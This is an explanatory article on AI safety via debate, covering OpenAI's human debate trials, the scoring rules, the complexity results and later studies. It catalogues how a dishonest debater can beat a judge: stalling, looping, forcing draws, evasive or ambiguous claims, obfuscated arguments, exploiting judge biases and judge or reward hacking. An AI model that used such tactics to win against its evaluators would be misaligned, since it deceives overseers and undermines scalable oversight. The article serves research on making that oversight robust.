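# Stalling, Confusing the Judge and Exploiting Judge Biases in AI Debate

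## How a debate is scored, and how winning can come apart from being right

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge names a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Other training methods ask people to judge a model's answers directly, and those judgments are useful only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Writeup*, an account of debate trials at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and wrong answers. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that are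 more capable than the supervisor.

Debate might help because it gives the judge a second expert with an interest in exposing flaws in the first one's argument. But the reward still goes to whoever wins, so the method works only if the true answer is also the easiest one to win with. That depends on the protocol, which is the set of rules for who speaks when, for how long, and how the judge decides.

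### The game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The game is zero-sum, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing". In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. After training, users need only the opening answer.

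Training works by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. One model argues both sides, one copy wins each debate, and training makes the winner's moves more likely. Each debater therefore faces an opponent of equal skill, and the two improve together. To save human time, a second model can be trained to imitate human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. By then the debaters have followed one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible ones, leaving out considerations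 such as the beaches, the weather in February or the merits of Hawaii. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because the switch concedes that the opponent had beaten the first answer. A single flaw is enough to lose the debate, however many good points surround it, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered.

A single transcript therefore proves little. Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI trials, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that a win is evidence for an answer only if the loser played well and raised the relevant criticisms. The reader has to take every unchallenged claim on trust. The combined effect of thousands of such verdicts on the model is what matters.

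To find out what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, right or wrong, and nobody argues back. The judge may ask it questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both with a total of 507 human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but the judges became more confident.

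In other experiments, debate tends to beat consultancy when the debaters can read a passage that the judge cannot see, but its lead weakens once the judge can read the passage too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats this as a sign that some of the gain comes from supplying the judge with evidence. Part of debate's lead may therefore have little to do with refuting lies.

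### Why honesty should win, and where the argument can break

Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim is easier to examine as three premises, because different dishonest tactics undermine different ones. Below, "the honest debater" means the one defending the better answer truthfully, and "the dishonest debater" means the one defending a worse answer by any means the rules allow.

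The first premise is that a false answer is harder to defend than to attack. A lie needs other lies to support it, and the opponent can attack each one. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see. If the picture shows a cat and the honest debater points to its green eye, a liar arguing for "dog" has to explain the green spot, perhaps as a blade of grass. But then there should be more green just above or below it. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge to check such claims, and Irving and colleagues found that this made lying extremely difficult.

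The liar in this story answers the question about the eye directly and in time. A debater that spends its remaining turns on something else, or makes statements too vague to contradict, never has to explain the missing grass. Delay and evasion undermine the first premise because they spare the liar the work that was supposed to make lying hard.

The premise has another weakness. In many experiments researchers assign the sides, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) raises the case of a model that is assigned the false side and believes it. Such a model is not lying, and it may argue as well as its opponent. The models in that study were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. Barnes would answer that debate is meant to draw out what a model knows, not to correct its ignorance. That seems right,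 but it means the judge can infer less from a win.

The second premise is that the opponent can find the flaw. Self-play makes this plausible, because two copies of one model have the same knowledge. But a debater can recognize that a conclusion is false without being able to identify which step of a long argument for it is wrong. An argument is obfuscated when it is wrong overall but neither debater can locate the faulty step. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts this difficulty in its research agenda, which states that honesty can be "intractably harder than deception" in some debate games.

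The third premise is that the judge recognises the flaw when the opponent points to it. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that judges might not. People are prone to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, so if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the opponent may struggle to correct it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) also found that rhetoric designed to exploit a bias moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

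The argument fails if any one of the three premises fails, and a developer would need more than these three. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adds "exploration guarantees", meaning reasons to believe that training tries out the better strategies.

### More than half, against every strategy

Barnes and colleagues state what the judge has to achieve. Honest play is optimal if, for every dishonest strategy, the judge prefers honesty to that strategy more than 50% of the time. Writing H for the honest strategy and D for a dishonest one, the condition is

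P(judge picks H when H debates D) > 1/2, for every D that the rules allow.

The threshold is one half because an honest debater can expect to win half its debates against an equally good honest opponent. If a dishonest strategy wins 51% of debates against that opponent, training will push the debater towards it.

The condition does not depend on what the judge does when both debaters lie. Barnes and colleagues therefore told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a judge who caught one debater lying could decide the debate on that alone. They left open how this assumption would affect real training, where both debaters might well be dishonest for a while.

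The word "every" makes the condition demanding, so a high average accuracy does not establish it. Suppose dishonest debaters use ten tactics equally often, and the judge is never fooled by nine of them but is fooled by the tenth 80% of the time. The judge's average accuracy is then 92%. A debater trained to win will drop the nine tactics that fail and use only the tenth, and the same judge's accuracy will fall to 20%.

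Something similar happened in the one machine experiment that Irving and colleagues ran. They trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. It was correct 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. The classifier then judged debates in which two programs, one honest and one arguing for a false digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded now clustered on two digits, with many 5s passing for 8s and many 4s for 9s. The liar had found these weak points by searching for moves that won. Irving and colleagues suspect the errors clustered because the debaters could reveal only the bright pixels of the pen stroke, so the honest one could not show darkness where an 8 would have had ink.

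In the same experiment, whether the liar had to name its false digit in advance mattered even more. With four pixels and the first move, the honest debater won 83.8% of the time when the liar had to commit to a digit. With the same judge, it won 51.0% of the time, just above the threshold, when the liar could leave its claim open and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

This affects how to interpret studies with human judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters defended fixed statements and were not trained against their judges, and the researchers say their results concern average-case rather than worst-case robustness. An accuracy of 57.6% in that setting is encouraging for debate as an aid to human judgment, but it is little evidence about the best dishonest strategy that a trained debater could discover.

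A judge's accuracy can also change during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracked a deliberately weakened AI judge through training under three formats. Its verdicts stayed most reliable when one model proposed an answer, a critic attacked it and the proposer replied. They were less reliable without the reply, and least reliable when the proposer spoke alone. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's accuracy once and then rely on that figure. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, which are mistakes that lean predictably one way.

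### A scoring rule that rewards exaggeration

Even with a perfect judge, the rule that turns verdicts into rewards can favour falsehood. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) gives an example in which a debate comes down to a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The judge then finds out whether the claim is true and gives the win to whoever was closer, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

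The 99.99% estimate is closer if the claim is true, and the 98% estimate is closer if it is false. The debater who exaggerates therefore wins 98% of the time, so a model trained to maximise its wins will learn to overstate its confidence.

The remedy is a proper scoring rule, one under which a debater gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The logarithmic score is an example. Each debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be the case, which is always zero or less, and higher is better. The expected scores are

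- honest: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098
- exaggerated: 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.184

The exaggerator still scores slightly better 98 times in 100. In the other two cases, it loses more than it gained in the 98 because it called the outcome nearly impossible. Any exaggeration lowers the expected score. If the true probability is p and a debater reports q, its expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the score is highest.

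Under this rule, training has to maximise the expected score rather than the number of wins. Irving and colleagues had seen a related problem with all-or-nothing payoffs. A Go player who is behind will start a large, risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A losing debater has the same reason to gamble on a misleading claim. Irving and colleagues suggested letting the judge give one debater any score between −1 and 1 and the opponent the negative of that score, which would penalise gambles that make the average result worse. The judge would then have to give a graded verdict, which takes more information than naming a winner.

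In real training nobody reveals the truth at the end, so debaters are scored against the judge's verdict, and a proper scoring rule rewards them for forecasting that verdict honestly. Suppose the judge misjudges 10% of claims, true and false alike. The chance that it will declare our claim true is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 88.4%, so a debater now earns the best expected score by reporting 88.4% instead of 98%. If the judge tends to err in one direction on some kind of claim, the debaters' reports will be biased in the same direction.

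### What complexity theory promises

Much of the early optimism about debate came from an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm that can check one short statement. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle only the problems it can solve directly. If a single model gives it a solution to check, it can settle the larger class of problems called NP. Each further round of reply and counter-reply adds harder problems, and if the number of rounds can grow with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

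Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers takes only about n rounds, so the judge does a few additions and one test instead of counting the primes. Narrowing a debate to a single disputed sub-claim, whose outcome decides the whole debate, is called recursion.

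Barnes and colleagues later added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and has not seen what was said since. In the complexity-theory analogy, this moves debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions have proofs too long to write out.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, so in effect he must have counted the primes himself. Nobody expected real models to do this. The hope, as Barnes and Christiano describe it, was that a model's internal shortcuts would let it navigate arguments far too large to write out. They came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where one party writes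 out a complete proof of manageable length and the other checks it with the help of some random choices.

Later theoretical work has partly addressed this problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a protocol for debaters with limited computing power in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. It applies to problems that can be broken into sub-claims so that small errors do not overturn the conclusion. But they also note that all earlier theory treats human judgment as a black-box oracle, which a protocol can only query, and their own proofs do the same. These theorems can therefore support the second premise, but they do not show whether people recognise a flaw when they see one.

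### The OpenAI human debates

In 2019 language models could not yet argue well enough to test this, so the OpenAI team used people. Debaters who understood physics stood in for highly capable AI systems, and judges without that knowledge stood in for the systems' supervisors. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other tried to win with a clearly worse answer.

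Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thinking about concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer.

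In the earliest debates, the two sides alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from an online marketplace read the transcripts. Later versions had a formal structure. In each round, both debaters made an argument of two to four claims in up to 250 characters, then objected to each other's argument in up to 250 more. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. In the 2020 work, Barnes and Christiano also required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which excluded careless people and experts.

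The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target far above one half because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage that the participants themselves could feel. They ran debates, found out how the dishonest side was winning, changed the rules and tried again. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this, and the trials do not yield reliable rates of success or failure. They can still show that a set of rules fails, because honesty has to win against every dishonest strategy, and a single tactic that reliably beats it is enough.

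The winning tactics can look alike in a transcript, since each ends with a wrong answer winning. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask who knows where the error is and why that knowledge doesn't decide the debate.

| Tactic | What the dishonest debater does | What happens to the error | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Spends turns or repeats questions to put off the decisive point | The opponent knows where it is but runs out of room, or the debate never ends | A false answer is harder to defend than to attack |
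| Evasion | Avoids definite statements, or changes what they mean when challenged | The opponent knows where it is but cannot pin it down | A false answer is harder to defend than to attack |
| Obfuscation | Builds a large argument with a faulty step somewhere inside | Neither debater can find it | The opponent can find the flaw |
| Appeal to bias | Argues in a way that the judge tends to favour regardless of truth | The opponent can point it out, but the judge gives it too little weight | The judge recognises the flaw when shown |

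## Delay: playing for time, repeating questions and forcing a draw

Instead of answering the argument against it, a losing debater can try to keep the judge from seeing the flaw in its case before the debate ends. Stalling is any move that makes the debate less likely to reach a claim the judge can decide. The definition is based on effect rather than motive because a judge who doesn't know the subject can rarely tell why a debater made a move.

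In one of the OpenAI debates about floating ice, the dishonest debater stalled in two ways in a single turn. The honest debater had asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice were denser in some places than in others. It would, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water however that weight is spread out. An air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, so answering "yes" would have come close to conceding the debate. The dishonest debater instead asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked the honest debater to explain why its answer was the same for two icebergs of different densities. Barnes and colleagues report that the dishonest debater understood the question and wanted to play for time.

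A debater who pretends to misunderstand forces the honest debater to use a turn explaining. Responding with a question is worse, because the honest debater must either drop its own line of attack to answer or ignore the question and look evasive. A rule against such moves would be hard to write, because honest debaters also need to ask for clarification.

In the free-text debates, both sides also tended to restate the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words, and judges lost track of which questions had been answered. Results were still unreliable when Barnes and colleagues brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. If a debater keeps repeating their case until the end, the judge has nothing to decide on, and the debate is in effect a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much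 as dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is useless.

The players in these trials were people, so the trials cannot show whether a model trained by self-play would learn to stall. Training would reward stalling over losing wherever an unfinished debate scores better than a lost one.

### Looping

Recursion should make stalling harder, because each round has to take up one sub-claim from the round before. But Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they call looping, which can arise if chance decides which debater chooses the sub-claim. The dishonest debater asks the same question again and recurses into it whenever it has control, so the debate can go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge understands.

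Suppose a debate has six rounds, the honest debater needs four useful steps to expose the flaw, and a fair coin decides who controls each round. The dishonest debater wastes every round it controls. The honest debater succeeds if it wins at least four of the six tosses, which happens in 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 of the 64 possible sequences, or about 34% of the time. If a repeated question also takes the debate back to where it started, the honest debater needs four wins in a row, which happens in only 8 of the 64 sequences, or 12.5% of the time.

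The effect of looping on the verdicts depends on how the judge treats an unfinished debate. A judge who guesses at random when the debate runs out would still pick the honest side in about 67% of these debates (34% plus half of the remaining 66%). Looping alone would then not make dishonesty the better strategy, though the result would be far below OpenAI's 90% target. But a judge could do worse than chance, because the team chose questions on which attentive judges often go wrong. If the judge sides with the false answer in more than about 76% of the unfinished debates, the dishonest debater wins more than half of all debates without having to defend that answer.

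### Limits on rounds and on words

The simplest remedy is a depth limit, which caps the number of rounds so that no debate can loop forever. In the 2019 version of the OpenAI rules, each recursion lowered the limit by one, and the judge had to decide when it reached zero. To be conservative, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue. With a depth limit, however, a staller only needs to use up the rounds.

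A known deadline causes a second problem, which abramdemski (2020) raised in *How should AI debate be judged?* on the AI Alignment Forum. Nobody can answer the last statement of a debate, so a debater can safely say anything there. One turn earlier, a debater can safely say anything that takes more than one turn to refute, and so on back through the debate. The proposed fix is to give the debate the same chance of ending after every round, so that each statement faces the same expected scrutiny.

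Random endings also cut honest arguments short. If a debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each round, a debater who needs four rounds gets them only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even when nobody stalls. Christiano preferred to keep the known limit and, when no rounds are left, have the judge accept a supporting claim only if it is self-evident. This removes most of the gain from a last-minute lie, but the judge will also discount an honest point that stalling has pushed to the end.

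Length limits restrict how much filler the judge has to read per turn. They also hurt the honest debater. Barnes and colleagues found it very hard to pin down an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters.

### Charging for control

Barnes and Christiano used recursion payments to try to stop looping. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next sub-claim. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is selected at random to choose. If neither is willing, the debate ends.

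The fee is meant to use what the debaters know. As Barnes explained to Filan, a judge who picked the sub-claim would be guessing, since each side says the other has made a mistake. The debaters know which mistake is real. An honest debater can pay several times, reach the flaw, win, and earn back everything it spent. A dishonest debater can pay to pursue an honest argument, but it will find no flaw and lose the money. Circular arguments should fail for the same reason, since paying to repeat the circle never produces a claim that the judge will accept.

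This works only if the fee is larger than the value of a wasted round. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and one more wasted round raises the dishonest debater's chance of winning from 20% to 35%. The round is worth 15 points, so a fee of 5 will not deter it. In general, if wasting a round raises the chance of winning from p to p′ and the prize is W, stalling pays whenever

(p′ − p) × W > fee.

Raising the fee doesn't fully solve the problem, because honest debaters pay it too. In the six-round illustration, suppose a win is worth 100 points and a loss nothing, and the judge tosses a coin if the debate runs out of rounds. An honest debater with no competition for control pays four fees to raise its expected prize from 50 to 100 points, so it will refuse any fee above 12.5 points. At that fee, a dishonest debater can bid for control until it has wasted three rounds, which leaves too few for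 the four useful steps. It pays 2.4 fees on average, or 30 points, and raises its expected prize by 33 points (42/64 of 50), so stalling is still profitable at the highest fee the honest debater will accept.

With twelve rounds instead of six, the honest debater finishes its refutation about 93% of the time, and persistent stalling raises the dishonest debater's expected prize by less than 4 points. A fee of 2 points per step is enough to deter stalling, and takes only 8 points from the honest debater for its four steps. In this illustration, then, the fee works only when there are many more rounds than an honest refutation needs. The extra rounds go unused if the fee works, but the judge must be prepared to read them.

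### What silence and concessions tell the judge

A debate can also stop early because no debater wants to continue, and the judge must then decide how to interpret this. Under the 2019 rules, a debater could either challenge an objection, which staked the debate on it, or concede it, which made it part of the argument. If the debaters conceded every objection and rounds remained, the judge was to assume that each conceded objection was more likely valid than not, and that no other claim had an obvious objection.

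Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this instruction was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has an incentive to raise any objection, however weak, that offers better odds. The honest debater will challenge the objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding does.

Suppose the weak objection would succeed 15% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, the objection decides the whole debate, and the honest debater's chance of winning falls from 90% to 85%. If conceding would leave that chance at, say, 88%, the honest debater concedes. A judge who follows the instruction then treats the objection as probably valid, though it has only a 15% chance of succeeding. But if the judge gives concessions that much weight, conceding would leave the honest debater's chance below 85%, so it will challenge the objection instead, and the dishonest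 debater's chance of winning rises from 10% to 15%. What the judge should infer from a concession therefore depends on how the debaters behave, which in turn depends on what the judge infers. Barnes and colleagues left this problem unresolved.

Replying to abramdemski, Christiano wrote that if nobody challenges a statement with N rounds remaining, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it for N rounds. If no time remains, the judge can infer nothing from the lack of a challenge. Christiano added that even with a fully trained system, the judge could draw only the weaker conclusion that neither debater expected to gain much by continuing.

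Recursion payments further weaken the inference that an unchallenged claim is true. With a 5-point fee and a 100-point prize, a debater will let a false claim pass if exposing it would raise the chance of winning by less than five percentage points. Stalling therefore makes silence harder to interpret in two ways. It uses up the time debaters need to object, and the fee that discourages it gives honest debaters a reason to stay silent.

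### Who gains from a draw

If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a debater who expects to lose gains a full point by forcing a draw. An obvious response is to make both debaters lose when the judge can't reach a verdict.

Vojtech Kovarik argues against this in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*. In his example, a debater has noticed a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater starts with a 50% chance of winning, and mentioning the flaw raises this to 55% whenever the judge is not confused. It will then win 49.5% of the time, lose 40.5% and confuse the judge in the remaining 10%. If confusion counts as a draw, speaking up is clearly better, because wins exceed losses by nine points instead of being level. If confusion counts as a loss for both,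 the debater's wins fall from 50% to 49.5% and it does better to keep quiet, so the penalty for draws discourages the criticism that debate depends on.

Another approach is to give debaters a reason to concede. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scheme in which the judge scores every turn. A debater gets +1 for apparently refuting the previous statement, −2 when the opponent refutes its own, and 0 for conceding. The penalty is larger than the reward because the debate may stop at random after any turn, before the opponent can refute a lie. Suppose the opponent will certainly refute a lie unless the debate stops first, which happens with probability p. With a penalty of only 1, the lie scores 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is always positive, so a beaten debater would keep lying. With a penalty of 2, it scores 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below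 one half, so conceding is the better choice.

The same penalty applies to an honest debater who faces a persuasive but false reply to a true objection. Unless the objection is at least twice as likely as the reply to convince the judge, the debater should resign and leave the false reply unchallenged. The author later withdrew the essay's main argument for the scheme in an edit. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest from dishonest play under any of these payoffs.

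Graded verdicts discourage gambles and also avoid the need to define a draw. FAR AI's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a set-up in which the debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence. But a debater who expects the judge to be 90% confident in the other side still gains by leaving the judge at 50%. Google DeepMind has since tried allowing draws in its training runs.

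Some rules that help the honest side also create new ways to delay. A person can't be copied for later cross-examination, so Barnes and colleagues had human debaters backtrack instead. If an opponent answered a question in an unexpected way, the players returned to the round the question was about, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. A debater about to lose could call for one replay after another, so the rule worked only because the players agreed to act in good faith. Relying on good faith seems acceptable for the trials, since real copies of AI debaters can be saved, but it means the human debates did not test the rule against a debater determined to stall.

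The team also sketched a version with two players on each side. A debater could accuse the opponent of changing an answer to suit the moment. The accuser would win outright if a teammate could tell the opponent's answer from one given by the opponent's partner, who had not seen the later rounds. A reader of the write-up pointed out that a blind guess between two answers succeeds half the time, so any team whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should make the accusation, whether or not it believes it.

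### How much the judge has to read

All of these tactics would matter less if the judge could ignore most of the debate, but Anthropic's debate project gave up that option in 2023. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that the project's judges evaluated one continuous transcript with no recursion, so any filler stayed in the text they had to weigh. The team expected this format to be less brittle, though it would make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and perhaps others impossible.

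At the other extreme, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. It proves that for every problem debate can efficiently settle in theory, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out every step of the checking computation, and the other points to a single step and says it is wrong. The judge reads the step's position, its result and its two inputs, and checks only that step. For a computation of s steps, this takes log<sub>2</sub> s + 3 bits.

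They conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem is. This is close to the minimum for a question in which every bit matters. By their formula, checking a computation of a million steps takes 23 bits, and a trillion steps takes 43. A staller cannot raise these small numbers by adding filler, because the judge never looks at it. The measure does not include the length of the transcript, which the debaters still have to produce.

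*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives an earlier bound of the same kind. The amount the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the number of human judgments depends on how sensitive the result is to errors in those judgments, not on the number of steps.

However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, like the earlier ones, assumes unlimited computing power. It also measures the judge's work in bits rather than minutes, and a person takes longer to read one step of a physics argument than to check one logical operation. They list as an open problem whether debates between real language models need so few queries.

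In the protocol that Li and colleagues designed for debaters with limited computing power, the honest debater may not know which sub-claim is false, so it picks one at random, favouring those that matter most. A single run is therefore guaranteed to catch a false answer only with probability ρ<sup>−d</sup>, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims and ρ measures how easily a few wrong sub-claims can overturn a conclusion. In their example, a claim is established if a majority of the published papers on a subject support it, and two-thirds are said to do so, which gives a ρ of 4. With five such levels, the guarantee is one chance in 1,024, so it takes about 2,360 runs to be 90% sure of catching the error, with the judge settling one small claim in each run. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgment from outside.

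## Evasion, ambiguous claims and misleading framing

A judge can settle a debate by checking one small claim only if it is clear what the claim means. The steps of a computation have clear meanings, but claims in ordinary language often don't. A dishonest debater can exploit this ambiguity by avoiding definite answers or reinterpreting earlier ones.

In the free-text OpenAI trials, the dishonest debater often ignored requests to focus on one point, said that a question was too poorly specified to answer, or replied to a criticism as though it had been about something else. Barnes and colleagues had instead expected the honest debater to bring the discussion to the flaw in the opposing argument. Using more capable judges did not solve the problem.

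Barnes told Filan that a layperson who reads closely and understands every sentence still can't tell which side's accusation is real. A debater can therefore avoid answering a criticism if it makes a counter-accusation that sounds equally serious.

The dishonest debater also tended to take control of the "narrative flow", and sometimes of the framework, the way the debate divided the problem into parts. A common dishonest argument divided the problem wrongly and then made true claims about the parts. Once the dishonest side had made a compelling case of this kind, an honest debater who could only attack it seemed to do worse than one who built an argument. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had a related concern, because policy debate, a form of competitive debating, has known imbalances between attack and defence. The team therefore required both sides to present a case and attack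 the other's, and to move at the same time. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends borrowing more rules from competitive debate to counter gaming by models.

### Recursion, and the ambiguity it exposed

These requirements did not stop debaters from dodging questions. The remedy was recursion. Because the judge rules on the disputed objection whether or not the debater has addressed it, changing the subject gains the debater little.

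But recursion also made missing context a worse problem. As the debate narrows, the judge sees less of the text that gave a claim its meaning, and the 250-character limit leaves little room to restore it.

Even the prime-counting debate can go wrong in this way. The primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the first count, the dishonest debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If challenged on the second, they list 5 and 7. "Between" may or may not include the endpoints, so a judge who sees only one of the counts has no reason to reject it. The total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

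Barnes and colleagues put the trick in a general form. The dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion Y in two steps, first that X is true and then that X implies Y. The wording of X has two readings:

| Reading of X | Is X true? | Does X imply Y? |
|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub> | Yes | No |
| X<sub>2</sub> | No | Yes |

The argument fails on either reading, because neither supports both steps. But the next round examines only one step, so the dishonest debater can claim to have meant X<sub>1</sub> if the honest debater attacks the first step, and X<sub>2</sub> if the honest debater attacks the second. Barnes and colleagues liken this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

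This problem arose in a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

Some invented numbers show what is wrong with this. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms and the air weighs almost nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 900 litres both before and after the air escapes. At first, 700 litres of ice and the 200-litre bubble are under water. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 900 litres of ice are under water. The ice now displaces 900 litres instead of 700, but the total displacement is the same, so no water spills.

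Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, X is true but does not imply Y. If it means the ice and the air together, X implies Y but is false. The honest debater can try to explain that the opponent needed the total displacement to rise and is now defending only the displacement of the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, and they expected less familiar concepts to cause much more trouble.

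If a claim has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent meant. Ambiguity becomes dangerous when settling the meaning takes more text than the judge can read. Take the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". The iceberg may or may not include the air. The displacement may refer to the volume under the waterline or to the effect of the iceberg's weight, and "weight" has two meanings that differ slightly because the surrounding air also holds the iceberg up a little. The iceberg may displace water, air or both. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 readings, though not all of them are sensible. The judge can't rule against a debater just for making an ambiguous claim, because the honest debater's claims are ambiguous too.

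### Asking a copy that does not know what comes next

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use, but nobody can list the answers to every question a hostile opponent might ask. Barnes told Filan that the solution came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that does not know what happened later. The team then defined the meaning of a statement as whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after making it.

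In the iceberg debate, cross-examination works like this:

1. The dishonest debater claims that the displacement increases, and the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment.
2. Before choosing which step to attack, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The question can be up to 200 characters long.
3. The copy answers, also in up to 200 characters. It does not know which step will come under attack, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient.
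4. The honest debater can put the same question to about ten copies. None of them sees the others' answers.
5. The honest debater chooses a step to attack and quotes one of the answers to the judge. The judge doesn't have to read the rest.

If the copies usually say they mean only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference by pointing out that the water spills over only if the total displacement rises, and an increase in submerged ice does not show such a rise.

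If the copies usually say that they mean the ice and the air, the honest debater instead attacks the premise by pointing out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water.

The copies may also refuse to choose or say that neither option is right. The honest debater can then reword the question to address their objection. If they still refuse, the honest debater can quote the refusals as evidence of evasion. Barnes and colleagues only hope this will work.

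A dishonest debater might try to evade a question by answering at random, but copies that cannot communicate will soon contradict one another. If each of ten copies picks either answer with equal probability, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.2%. A debater whose copies give one answer 90% of the time avoids a contradiction in about 35% of cases, but it has effectively committed to that answer, and the honest debater can plan its attack around it.

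### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems in theory. Without it, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could search all the possible debates using about as much memory as one transcript takes up. The transcript can't be longer than the judge can read, so such debates have difficulty with any object too large to describe in it.

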